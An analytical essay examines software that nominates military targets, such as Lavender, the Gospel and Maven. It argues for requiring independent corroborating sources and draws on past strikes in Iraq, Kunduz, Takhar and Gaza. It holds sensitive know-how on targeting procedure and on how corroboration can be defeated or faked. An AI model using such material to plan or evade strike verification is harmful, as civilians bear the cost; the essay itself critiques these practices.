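# Requiring independent sources before striking targets nominated by software

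## How software nominates targets and what a second source is for

Armed forces now use software that searches large stores of intelligence and proposes people, buildings or equipment to strike. Such a proposal is called a nomination, whether the software produced it alone or with an analyst's help. Under both Israeli and US procedures, a person then decides whether to approve the strike. One proposed safeguard, a corroboration rule, treats the nomination as a lead and requires a stated number of independent sources, usually two, to support it before anyone approves the strike.

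Three systems recur in the debate. Lavender, an Israeli system, scores Palestinians on how likely each is to belong to a militant group, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation republished in the NZ Herald. The Israeli military instead describes it as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), also Israeli, suggests physical targets such as tunnels and rocket sites to analysts. The Maven Smart System, a US military platform whose main contractor is Palantir, combines many data feeds on one map and marks possible targets there.

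Speed is a large part of the appeal of software that nominates targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel system, which then generated 100 a day. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. A strike on the first day killed at least 123 children at a school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes.

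### From collected data to an approved strike

In a hypothetical case, a military is at war with an armed group, and its software nominates a man named Karel as a member.

The data behind the nomination may come from several intelligence disciplines, or ways of collecting intelligence. *How the IC Works*, an introduction to the US intelligence agencies, and *What is Intelligence?*, from ODNI, the office that oversees them, both list six.

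| Discipline | What it draws on | Example in Karel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence | Intercepted communications and other signals | Calls between a phone registered to Karel and a known commander |
| Human-source intelligence | People who report what they know | An informant who names Karel as a member |
| Imagery intelligence | Pictures from satellites, aircraft and other devices | Drone video of a man entering a house |
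| Geospatial intelligence | Imagery combined with geographic data | A map that gives the coordinates of the house and its neighbors |
| Measurement and signature intelligence | Technical readings of an object's distinctive characteristics | Ground sensors that register digging under the house |
| Open-source intelligence | Publicly available material | A public post in which Karel mentions moving to that street |

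The next step is fusion, which merges data from several sources into one record, score or picture. Israel's signals intelligence division, Unit 8200, and its spy agency, the Mossad, built a common database called "the pool" after communication failures in the 2006 Lebanon war. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Before Maven, analysts might have to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, estimated that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

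Fusion is therefore useful, but it can attach information to the wrong person. If Karel gave his phone to a cousin last year and it is still registered to Karel, the cousin's calls go into Karel's file, alongside records that really are about Karel.

Software then searches the merged data for patterns. Lavender reportedly learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives and looked for those characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, giving almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequent changes of address and phone number. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) calls such characteristics proxy features. They correlate with membership, weakly individually and more strongly in combination, but do not make anyone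 a lawful target. Someone also has to choose the score at which a person is nominated, and all else being equal, a lower threshold will catch more fighters and more civilians.

Computer-vision models in Maven look for objects in satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around possible targets on the user's screen. In a talk reported by DefenseScoop (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how a user can turn an object on the map into a detection with a few mouse clicks. The detection then moves into a workflow that leads to proposed courses of action. Maven now also includes a large language model. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders and rank them by strategic importance.

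At this point Karel's file reaches an analyst. Israel's military, the IDF (2024), says in a statement last updated in October 2026 that only a trained human analyst may identify a target, that an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification, and that an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The commander also weighs legal and humanitarian considerations, including the expected harm to civilians. The Post investigation in the NZ Herald found that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to check recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender.

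US doctrine divides the work into more stages. Under *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, staff first develop a nominated entity until it meets set standards, then place it on a list of candidate targets. Target vetting may follow, in which intelligence agencies check the accuracy of the intelligence behind the target. The next stage, validation, determines whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander then approves a prioritized list. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Planners match weapons to targets during the process, which Defense One (2026) describes as ending with tasking orders to the units that will carry out the strikes.

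Vetting is the stage most likely to reveal that Karel's phone was misattributed, but it is optional. *JP 3-60* reserves it for targets that the commander thinks are at high risk of mischaracterization or may have both military and civilian uses, because vetting everything would overstretch the intelligence agencies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) advises against skipping it and warns that doing so may significantly raise the commander's operational risk. The Decoder reports that vetting is still optional under current doctrine, although one former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to leave it out. Reserving vetting for doubtful cases is a problem because a file that is wrong but complete and consistent gives the commander little reason to doubt the target.

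### The three facts a strike depends on

A strike on Karel is justified only if three separate facts hold. He must belong to a class of people the military may lawfully attack, here the members of the armed group. The man under observation must be Karel. And he must be where the weapon lands when it lands. These are questions of class, identity and location, and they apply to buildings as well as people.

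The division broadly follows Wolf, who also separates out a prior legal question, which is whether members of a given group are lawful targets at all. Officials and lawyers settle that for the whole group, and they cannot settle it with an informant's report or a satellite image. Intelligence can show that a particular person belongs to the group, and then help to identify and find that person.

In older forms of combat, a single observation often settles these questions. A soldier who sees an enemy uniform learns the wearer's class and location at once, and doesn't need a name. Software like Lavender instead classifies people from stored data, when their location may be unknown, so someone must then find them. In the reported Israeli practice, a separate program called Where's Daddy? alerted operators when a nominated person reached home. Public accounts do not explain which sensors it used,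 but a system that tracks people by their phones establishes where the phones are, not necessarily where the people are.

A military that checks one of the facts carefully can still get another wrong. Wolf gives the example of a factory that a military correctly judges to be a lawful target after gathering extra evidence. Its pilots attack from very high altitude for their own safety, cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones nearby, and hit the wrong building.

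Karel's case can go wrong in the same way. An honest, well-placed informant correctly reports that Karel is a member, which confirms his class but doesn't show who is carrying the phone the military is tracking. Drone video then shows a man walking into a house just as the phone arrives there, which confirms that the man with the phone is in the house. The file now holds two accurate sources from two disciplines, but neither identifies the man, who is the cousin.

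A captured membership list with Karel's name on it would not help, because it would only support the one fact already established, that Karel is a member. A clear photograph of the man's face would help, because comparing it with a reliable picture of Karel could show whether they are the same person. So a count of sources means little until someone states which fact each supports.

The Post investigation reported nearly the reverse problem. A soldier described using facial recognition to match photographs of people in their homes with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared to be accurate, so identity and location seemed correct, but some soldiers worried about class because nothing corroborated that the people were still active members.

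### A second reader and a second source

The basic corroboration rule forbids approving a strike on a target nominated by software until at least two independent intelligence sources, from outside the data the software used, support the nomination. Sources are independent when their errors have no shared cause, so a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely. The militaries concerned have used similar rules before. According to three people familiar with Unit 8200's target bank, its list of targets ready for attack, analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources. Two people said the military had a similar requirement for Lavender and relaxed it at the start of the Gaza war.

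The rule is easy to confuse with a requirement that a second person check the nomination. The two safeguards catch different mistakes.

A second reader examines the data that the software has already used. Wolf describes a realistic version as a plausibility test, in which an operator looks at the proposed target, and perhaps some of the underlying data, and judges whether the proposal looks right. A good reader can catch errors of interpretation. For example, Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and Unit 8200's early language tools could not separate the coded conversations from the ones about fruit. An experienced Arabic speaker who listens to the whole call may well hear the difference. But neither that listener nor any additional reader will discover that the phone has changed hands if the only record of its owner is out of date.

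A second source adds information the software did not have. In Karel's case, it might be a neighbor who knows both men, or a camera that captures the face of the man with the phone. Either could reveal the mistake because it doesn't rely on the phone registration.

New information still has to be relevant to the likely mistake. Wolf gives an example of an operator using a feature that the software had not used: operators reportedly checked that a person nominated by Lavender was male. The reported reasoning was that the groups had no known female operatives, so the check would remove women nominated in error but leave every wrongly nominated man on the list.

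A second source is also harder to get than a second reader. It may require a drone flight or a risky meeting with an informant, while a second reader needs only time at a screen. Wolf points out that any added check slows the work and will lead operators to reject some genuine targets. Careful reading is still necessary with a second source, because an analyst can misunderstand a neighbor as easily as a phone call.

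Official descriptions of human review tend not to specify which of the two safeguards it provides. The IDF states that its tools cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target, but its account of the Gospel has the analyst examine a suggestion using the sources behind it, plus additional sources to the extent that they are relevant. An analyst who rereads the original sources and agrees with the software could apparently satisfy that wording without any new data. US target vetting is similarly ambiguous. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as a review of the target's file and the supporting intelligence, which outside experts can do thoroughly without collecting more intelligence.

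The requirement that sources come from outside the software's data is also hard to meet. Israel's pool was supposed to hold all military intelligence. If a nomination draws on everything the military has collected, a source outside that data must be newly collected or withheld from the software. Commanders may also have trouble telling where a recommendation came from. Former senior officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one of them doubted that the people who prepared the reports always knew.

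## Two-source practice in intelligence and targeting before AI

Military and intelligence staff sought second sources long before software nominated targets. They accepted sources ranging from a radar station to an informant on the phone, and did not always confirm that one source was independent of another. The practice worked most clearly in nuclear warning. Air strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, near Kunduz in 2009 and in Takhar in 2010 killed civilians, even though commanders in all three episodes had more than one source of some kind for at least some of the strikes.

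### Separate grades for the source and the report

NATO forces grade intelligence reports on the Admiralty scale. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The article *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces the US Army's version, from field manual FM 2-22.3. An A source has a history of complete reliability, an E source has a history of invalid information, and an F means the analyst knows too little to judge. The best credibility grade, 1, is for information that is logical, consistent with other relevant information and confirmed by independent sources. Information that is logical and consistent but unconfirmed gets a 2, "probably true".

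The scale grades the source and the report separately because good sources make mistakes and bad ones sometimes tell the truth. If an informant with an excellent record reports that Karel has moved into a certain house, the report is graded A2. It becomes an A1 if a shopkeeper who has never met the informant mentions delivering Karel's groceries there. If the shopkeeper only heard the news from the informant, analysts call it circular reporting and the grade stays at A2, because the second account repeats the first.

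Consistency and confirmation are separate conditions for a rating of 1, and they are easy to confuse under pressure. A car outside the house and a light in the window are as consistent with Karel's cousin living there as with Karel living there, so they don't show which man it is. A rough test is whether the second source would have looked any different if the first had been wrong.

The scale is an incomplete safeguard. Its definition of a 1 leaves analysts to judge for themselves whether sources are independent. A grade also describes a report without specifying how it may be used, so neither a 1 nor a 3 determines whether a strike is allowed.

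### Two kinds of sensor for a missile attack

The officers who watch for a nuclear attack on the United States look for confirmation from two sensors that detect different physical effects, a practice called dual phenomenology. In the 1980 system, infrared satellites would first detect the heat of a missile's burning motor, and ground radars would then track the missile itself. Soviet intercontinental missiles would appear first on the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, and missiles from submarines off the east or west coast would appear first on the Pave Paws radars.

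Infrared satellites and radars rely on different physics, so whatever fools one is unlikely to fool the other. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes a false alarm that began when a satellite system registered reflected sunlight as the flames of a handful of missiles. Reflected sunlight does not produce a radar echo. On 3 October 1979, according to the National Security Archive, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference. A drifting object has no burning motor for an infrared satellite to detect.

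The false alarm of 9 November 1979 set off a much larger response. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains strapping themselves into their combat chairs after a warning of a massive Soviet strike. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert and that the airborne command post known as the "doomsday plane" took off. The cause was a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put the tape into a computer at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that issued the warnings. The warning center was in contact with the radar sites, and their radars showed no attack.

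In 1980 false attack signals appeared on military displays again, this time because of a faulty 46-cent chip, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. In three of the four false alarms that PBS describes, officers decided against a response when satellites showed no sign of a massive attack.

The alarms of November 1979 and 1980 both began in the computers between the sensors and the officers, while the sensors worked correctly. A training tape can simulate both satellite and radar data, so a screen fed by the tape could have appeared to show two kinds of sensor agreeing. The warning center found the error because it could check with the radar sites directly instead of relying on the computer's picture. Two sensors protect against a faulty computer only if data from at least one of them reaches the decision-maker without passing through that computer.

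Corroboration is also unusually easy in missile warning. The satellites and radars operate continuously, so checking a second source adds no delay or risk. Officers know what each sensor should detect if an attack is real, which makes a blank radar screen strong evidence that there is no attack. An informant's failure to see someone is much weaker evidence that the person is absent, because the informant may have been somewhere else.

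### Two informants for the Afghan target list

By 2009 the US military in Afghanistan had a sourcing standard for people as well. Two US generals told Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff that the standard required two verifiable human sources and substantial additional evidence before a person could be added to the military's list of targets to kill or capture. The committee published their account that August. The list then held 367 people, including about 50 drug traffickers with links to the insurgency. The military did not restrict the use of force against them on the battlefield, but it did not authorize assassinations elsewhere.

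As written, this is stricter than a basic two-source rule because it specifies the intelligence discipline and requires further evidence beyond the two sources. Human sources make sense for this kind of target, since a trafficker's payments to the Taliban are easier to learn about from people than from aerial photographs.

But the generals did not explain what made a source verifiable or how much additional evidence was substantial, and the precise rules of engagement were classified. They also did not say whether the sources had to be independent. The committee's staff noted that it was easy to accuse someone of drug dealing in Afghanistan but hard to prove or disprove the charge. Two informants might repeat the same rumor or belong to the same faction that wanted a rival dead. An officer could verify that each informant existed and had access to the trafficker without discovering the connection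 between them.

The standard also applied to putting a name on the list, which mostly depends on whether the person belongs to a class that may be targeted. Troops still had to establish the person's identity and location, perhaps months later, and the generals did not describe any two-source requirement for that step. They also gave no figures for how many proposed names the standard kept off the list, so their account shows that a demanding rule existed but not how well it worked.

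### Satellite phones and informants in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States launched 50 air strikes against Iraqi leaders, and none killed the intended person. Human Rights Watch investigated four of the strikes for its report *Off Target* and found that they had killed 42 civilians.

| Place | Intended target | Reported or probable sources | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
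| Al-Dura, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | A CIA informant | 1 |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra | Ali Hassan al-Majid, who was in charge of southern Iraq | Human sources, to verify the target | 17 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | A satellite phone intercept and an informant | About 18 |
| Al-Karrada, Baghdad | Watban, Saddam Hussein's half-brother | Probably a satellite phone intercept | 6 |

US intelligence located some of the leaders through their Thuraya satellite phones, which contained GPS chips. The table does not support treating all of the strikes as a lesson about relying on a single source. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*, the Pentagon said that other sources bolstered its intelligence. Human Rights Watch agreed that the United States had undoubtedly looked for corroboration, probably mainly from informants, who turned out to be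 wrong.

The strike on al-Mansur was based on an intercept and an informant, so it would apparently have satisfied a rule that merely counted sources. But the intercept could not identify a single house in a dense neighborhood. A Thuraya phone's coordinates were accurate only to within 100 meters, a circle of about 31,400 square meters, while the bombs had a published accuracy of 13 meters. Something else must have identified the house, presumably the informant. If so, the military had two sources for the claim that Saddam Hussein was in the area but only one for the claim that he was in the building it destroyed.

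The intercept did not identify the caller either. Human Rights Watch could not determine how US Central Command, which ran the war, connected a phone to a particular user. It speculated that analysts might have matched callers' voices against a database.

The sources may also not have been independent. Human Rights Watch thought it highly likely that Iraqi leaders assumed the Americans were tracking their phones, and Central Command took the risk seriously enough to stop its own troops from using Thurayas in early April 2003. An adversary who knows how a military collects intelligence can try to supply both of its sources. If an aide carried a leader's phone to an empty house and spread word that the leader was there, the intercept and the informant would agree because the same deception had produced both. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

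Commanders had little time to examine their sources. At al-Mansur, 45 minutes passed between the first report of Saddam Hussein's presence and the explosions, and the bomber's flight took about 12 of them. Staff might be able to call a second source in the remaining half hour, but they would struggle to find out where that source's information came from.

The military was also slow to learn how its sources had performed after the strikes. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the process of assessing strikes was "broken" and could not keep up with the fighting. This also undermines corroboration, because the Admiralty scale grades a source's reliability on its history. A run of failed strikes should have lowered confidence in the phone intercepts and in the informants who seemed to confirm them.

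Human Rights Watch recommended that the United States stop basing strikes solely on satellite phone intercepts, and that it strike densely populated areas only when the intelligence is highly reliable. The second recommendation is more demanding, because adding even an unreliable informant to an intercept would satisfy the first.

### One informant and a video at Kunduz

On 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometers from a German-led base at Kunduz, and the insurgents enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off the fuel. ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, which reproduces a 2021 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, gives the timeline. An informant told the base about the hijacking at about 8 p.m. An aircraft found the tankers after midnight and sent video of many people around them.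 The informant then reported that there were no civilians at the sandbank. The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, had the informant called at least seven times to check this. Klein then ordered the strike, and US jets dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1:49 a.m.

Nobody has established how many people died. An Afghan commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians. The UN mission listed 109, and Germany made payments to the families of 91. Two of the dead were brothers aged 12 and 8, whose father brought the case to the European court.

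Observers disagreed about how many sources Klein had. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Washington Post reported that he had relied on a single informant, which would have violated NATO rules aimed at reducing civilian casualties. A spokesman for ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, denied any breach. Marchant, in *Insufficient Knowledge in Kunduz*, counts three: the B-1B bomber that found the tankers, the two F-15E jets that replaced it, and the informant.

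Both counts are defensible because they answer different questions. The aircraft and the informant agreed about where the tankers were and what was happening around them. The dispute was over whether everyone on the sandbank was an insurgent, and the aircraft provided much less evidence about that. The B-1B's crew could see small arms or rocket-propelled grenades on many of the roughly 70 people, but not on all of them. The jets' grainy infrared footage could not show whether anyone was armed. Taliban fighters also dressed like civilians, so their clothing would not have identified them.

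Klein therefore had one source for the claim that no civilians were present, since all seven calls went to the same man, through an interpreter. Asking an informant again can reveal that a situation has changed or catch him in a contradiction, but it cannot reveal a mistake he keeps making or a lie he tells consistently.

Germany's federal prosecutor, however, concluded that Klein had no reason to doubt the informant and closed the criminal investigation. The informant had given reliable information a few days earlier, and his description matched the video. It was also the middle of the night during Ramadan, and the nearest village was at least 850 meters away. But in a leaked passage quoted by Marchant, NATO's investigators called dependence on one human source "inadequate" for such a complex target area, even after considering the aerial imagery.

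The two conclusions are compatible, since the prosecutor was deciding whether Klein had committed a crime and NATO was assessing the quality of his intelligence. NATO's investigators were right about the intelligence. The match with the video was evidence that the informant could see the sandbank or had spoken to someone who could, but it didn't show that he was right about the people there, because a crowd of villagers collecting fuel would have looked much the same.

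One pilot told the other that something did not feel right, and they repeatedly asked to fly low over the tankers as a show of force, which would have scattered the crowd. Klein refused. The pilots went ahead partly because they assumed the controller on the ground might have more information. The controller was working from the informant and the aircraft video, so the additional source that reassured the pilots may not have existed.

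Better information was hard to get that night. A German parliamentary inquiry recorded an argument that the force's reconnaissance equipment was either unavailable or unsuitable for use in the dark (Bundestag, 2011). Germany later introduced Heron drones to fill the gap. Under a two-source rule, Klein would have had to either wait, perhaps letting the insurgents free the tankers, or strike without the second source.

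### A phone number in Takhar

A year later, on 2 September 2010, a US air strike hit an election campaign party in Takhar, another northern province. Local villagers, the Afghan government and Western researchers believed that the strike killed ten civilians, according to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*. One of them was Zabet Amanullah, a parliamentary candidate's agent. ISAF announced that the strike had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar. *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011), an investigation for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organization, drew on interviews with survivors, Afghan officials and senior officers in the Special Forces unit responsible.

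emptywheel's *killing democracy with bad intelligence* (2011) reproduces a passage in which the unit told Clark how it had reached its target. A detainee in US custody first gave information that led the unit to identify one of his relatives, Amin, as the shadow deputy governor. Analysts then monitored cell phones to map the network around Amin. They came to believe that he had started using the SIM card of one of the numbers he had been calling, a card that belonged to Amanullah.

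This real case contains the same error as Karel's. The detainee's information supported the claim that Amin was a Taliban official, and the phone monitoring showed where the SIM card was and that it was in contact with Amin's network. Two disciplines contributed, and each may have been accurate. But the strike depended on a third claim, that Amin was now carrying Amanullah's phone, which the analysts apparently only inferred. Amanullah was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001, so a call from a serving commander was weak evidence that the phone had changed hands.

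More monitoring of the same phone would not have exposed the mistake, because every new call and location would have gone into Amin's file with the same wrong name attached. A senior Special Forces officer said that the unit was not tracking names but "targeting the telephones" (Clark, quoted in Foust, 2011, *Pretty Unreal*). Written records can similarly share an error, as they did before US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

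A second source on Amanullah's identity would have been easy to find. Clark thought the military's crucial failure was not checking its intercepts against human intelligence, and The Independent noted that watching election coverage on national television or talking to local people could have been enough. Neither source would have relied on the analysts' theory about the SIM card. Takhar is therefore a stronger argument for a corroboration rule than Kunduz, where a useful second source might not have been available in time.

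ISAF never accepted that it had made a mistake. It maintained that Amin and Amanullah were the same man, even though Clark's project had found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him there. Clark called the evidence against the military's account overwhelming, and an interview with the supposed victim is hard to dismiss. An error rate based on the military's own findings would count the Takhar strike as a success.

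### What published doctrine requires

The Afghan list had an explicit two-source standard, and reporting on Kunduz described a NATO rule against relying on one source. But the public evidence does not establish a similar requirement in the general targeting doctrine of either the United States or NATO.

The most detailed US guidance is the Joint Chiefs' *Target Development Standards*, a 230-page manual that covers the whole Department of Defense but not lethal operations by the CIA. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) summarizes its main requirements, which are that a target must perform a function for the adversary and pass validation. The Joint Chiefs warn, in bold type, that a failure of due diligence can have negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies. Aftergood's summary does not mention a minimum number of sources,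 and target vetting does not set one.

There is even less public evidence for NATO. The rule described in reporting on the Kunduz strike concerned civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and ISAF disputed that Klein had broken it. Marchant used the strike to examine what standard of intelligence commanders must meet before attacking, and found the required quality and quantity "far from clear".

A general two-source rule could still exist in classified orders, since Marchant describes targeting protocols as some of the most secretive documents any military holds. But the two-source requirements that have become public applied to a particular list, campaign or unit, such as Unit 8200's target bank before the Gaza war. Commanders can presumably relax a local rule more easily than they can rewrite doctrine, and with less chance that anyone outside the military will notice.

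## The reported two-source rule for Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military provides the closest known example of a rule requiring corroboration of targets nominated by software. It reportedly required two pieces of "human-derived intelligence" to validate a prediction from Lavender, then cut the number to one at the start of the Gaza war in October 2023. The Washington Post learned of the rule from people who spoke anonymously. The military has publicly described its procedures several times without saying how many sources it requires.

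### Who described each requirement

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems. Eight months earlier, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, had reported that the military used Lavender with little human oversight. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to find targets.

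| Claim | People who made it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts had to confirm findings for the target bank with at least two independent sources, and keep the information up to date | Three | The Washington Post |
| A senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the bank | Five | The Washington Post |
| A Lavender prediction needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence, and the military cut this to one at the start of the war | Two | The Washington Post |
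| Some soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all | One soldier; another person said more generally that the military sometimes cut all the intelligence work | The Washington Post |
| At times, soldiers only had to confirm that the target was male | One | The Washington Post |
| Before the bombing of suspected junior militants' homes, the only human check was that the target was male | A senior officer, "B.", and an unstated number of others | Abraham |

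Two of the Post's sources said there was no corroboration at all in some cases, though only the soldier gave details. The officers who spoke to Abraham support their accounts. They said approval was given, about two weeks into the war, to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. But the officers were describing a policy, whereas the soldier described poorly trained troops who skipped a step. Training and audits might stop troops from ignoring a rule, but they would not help if commanders had withdrawn it.

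The dates are also hard to reconcile. One of Abraham's officers said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, so it would have ended about when the approval reportedly began. Another officer said that a few weeks into the war, the military extended its home-tracking software to everyone on Lavender's list.

Press coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. Schrader (2024), in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, wrote that the Guardian had confirmed the +972 report. According to The Washington Times (2024), however, the Guardian worked from the accounts that the same six officers had given Abraham, so both publications relied on one set of witnesses. The Post did its own interviews, so its report is better corroboration, although some of its anonymous witnesses could also have spoken to Abraham.

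### Two pieces are not two sources

Target-bank analysts reportedly needed independent *sources*, while Lavender's users needed *pieces* of human-derived intelligence, and nobody told the Post that the pieces had to be independent. One informant who reports twice supplies two pieces, and Colonel Klein's informant at Kunduz could have supplied seven. This wording may be the reporters' rather than the military's, so it would be a mistake to rely on it too heavily, but no more exact version is public.

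The Post does not define "human-derived". The term could describe intelligence from people, such as informants and prisoners, or intelligence produced by a human analyst rather than an algorithm. The article supports both readings, since it contrasts AI systems with human analysts in one passage and algorithms with human sourcing in another.

If "human-derived intelligence" means intelligence from people, the rule resembles the American standard for the Afghan target list, which also called for two human sources. An informant who knows Karel could reveal that Lavender has scored the wrong man. The rule is much weaker if the term includes an analyst's work. An analyst could listen to a call from Karel's old phone, write a note that Karel was speaking to a commander, and file the note as human-derived intelligence, even though Lavender might have used the same call in its score.

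The rule also reportedly served to check Lavender's prediction that a person belonged to a militant group. Even two excellent informants could be right about membership and miss that the person's phone had changed hands. B. told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way, when a son, an older brother or a stranger had a Hamas member's phone. Even the original two-piece rule could have missed many of these mistakes unless someone also used it to check identity.

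One of the Post's sources described corroboration as work that came after the nomination: "You start with Lavender, and then you do the intelligence work." This person thought it was acceptable in wartime to cut that work in half, and objected only that the military sometimes went on to cut all of it. Cutting two pieces of corroboration to one still leaves some outside check on the software, if the remaining piece comes from outside it, but cutting both leaves no outside check.

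### Overlap with Lavender's own data

A human-derived report can already be part of the score it is supposed to confirm. The Post's sources said that being named in Hamas files could raise a person's rating. Suppose soldiers capture a Hamas membership list naming Karel, and his score rises when the list is added to the database that Lavender searches. An analyst who then cites the list as corroboration is counting the same evidence twice.

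Lavender's training examples can also create overlap. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 explained a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system with the same underlying technology. The tool used positive-unlabeled learning, in which developers supply one group of people they have labeled as militants and a much larger unlabeled group, which may include both civilians and undiscovered militants. The algorithm then looks for people in the larger group who resemble the labeled ones.

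The score therefore depends on the labels, some of which may have come from informants. Suppose an informant falsely accused ten of his rivals three years ago, and analysts labeled them as militants. Karel scores highly because he often calls several of them. An analyst now asks the same informant about Karel, and the informant accuses him too. The analyst has a high score and a human report, but both come from the same informant's grudge.

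One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. According to the source, including them made the software more likely to select other civilians with similar patterns of communication.

The IDF offers the reassurance that its tools use intelligence analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorized. Using assessed intelligence probably does remove some bad data, but it also makes independence harder to achieve, because the tool may already contain an informant's report that an analyst has assessed and filed. A new report from someone who had never contributed to the database would be much better corroboration. The rule as reported would have allowed such a report but not required it.

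Nobody outside the military can measure the overlap. Human Rights Watch concluded that, without access to Lavender, it is impossible to know fully which data raise a person's score. It also could not document how far the military combined its digital tools with other intelligence.

### A sample in place of individual checks

According to Abraham's sources, the military at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. After that check, the military authorized its sweeping use.

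A result of 90 percent from a sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so sampling error matters less than what the staff counted as correct. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so someone could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. If the staff counted such people as correct, fewer than 90 percent were members of the armed wing. The staff may also have checked the sample against the same phone records that Lavender used, in which case they would have repeated its mistakes about who owned which phone.

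The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, the military attacked people with lower scores. B. also said that the list peaked at 37,000 people, but that its length changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that broader definitions brought in police officers and civil defense workers. At the sample's 10 percent error rate, 3,700 people on the longest list would have been misidentified, but the rate could have been considerably higher by then. The military was unlikely to learn this from its strikes because, according to Abraham's sources, it had stopped checking whether strikes on junior militants had killed the intended person.

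Even an accurate sample could not replace a corroboration rule, because a sample only estimates how many nominations are wrong and corroboration helps analysts find out which ones. An analyst could not tell from the 90 percent figure whether Karel's nomination was one of the mistaken tenth. One of Abraham's sources said that the military treated mistakes "statistically", and that officers could proceed without knowing that the software was right about a particular person.

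Another officer defended this approach, arguing that verification was worth an intelligence officer's time when the target was a senior commander, but that a military at war could not investigate every junior militant. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. An exhausted or vengeful analyst can be a poor judge, and thousands of investigations would have required many staff. But B.'s argument is a better reason to let software nominate targets than to act on its nominations without a second source. A shortage of analysts could equally be a reason to approve fewer strikes.

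### A check that the target was male

According to B., an officer carrying out the remaining human check spent about 20 seconds on each nomination and handled dozens a day. The officer confirmed that the target was a man, apparently by listening to a voice. If he was, and the expected harm to civilians was within the permitted limit, the military could bomb his home. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

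If Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, a female voice meant something had gone wrong. The software might have nominated a woman by mistake, or a militant might have given his phone to his wife. The check could catch both errors in seconds, so it was better than no check.

Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a militant's old phone. Many of them would have been men. Karel's cousin would pass a check that the target is male, as would a teenage boy whose voice had broken. One source said Lavender marked some minors.

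The value of the check depends on what proportion of the wrongly nominated people were women, which neither investigation gives. The check would remove half of the errors if half were women, but only a tenth if nine in ten were men. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because software that learns from male militants and the people they talk to seems likely to make most of its mistakes about men.

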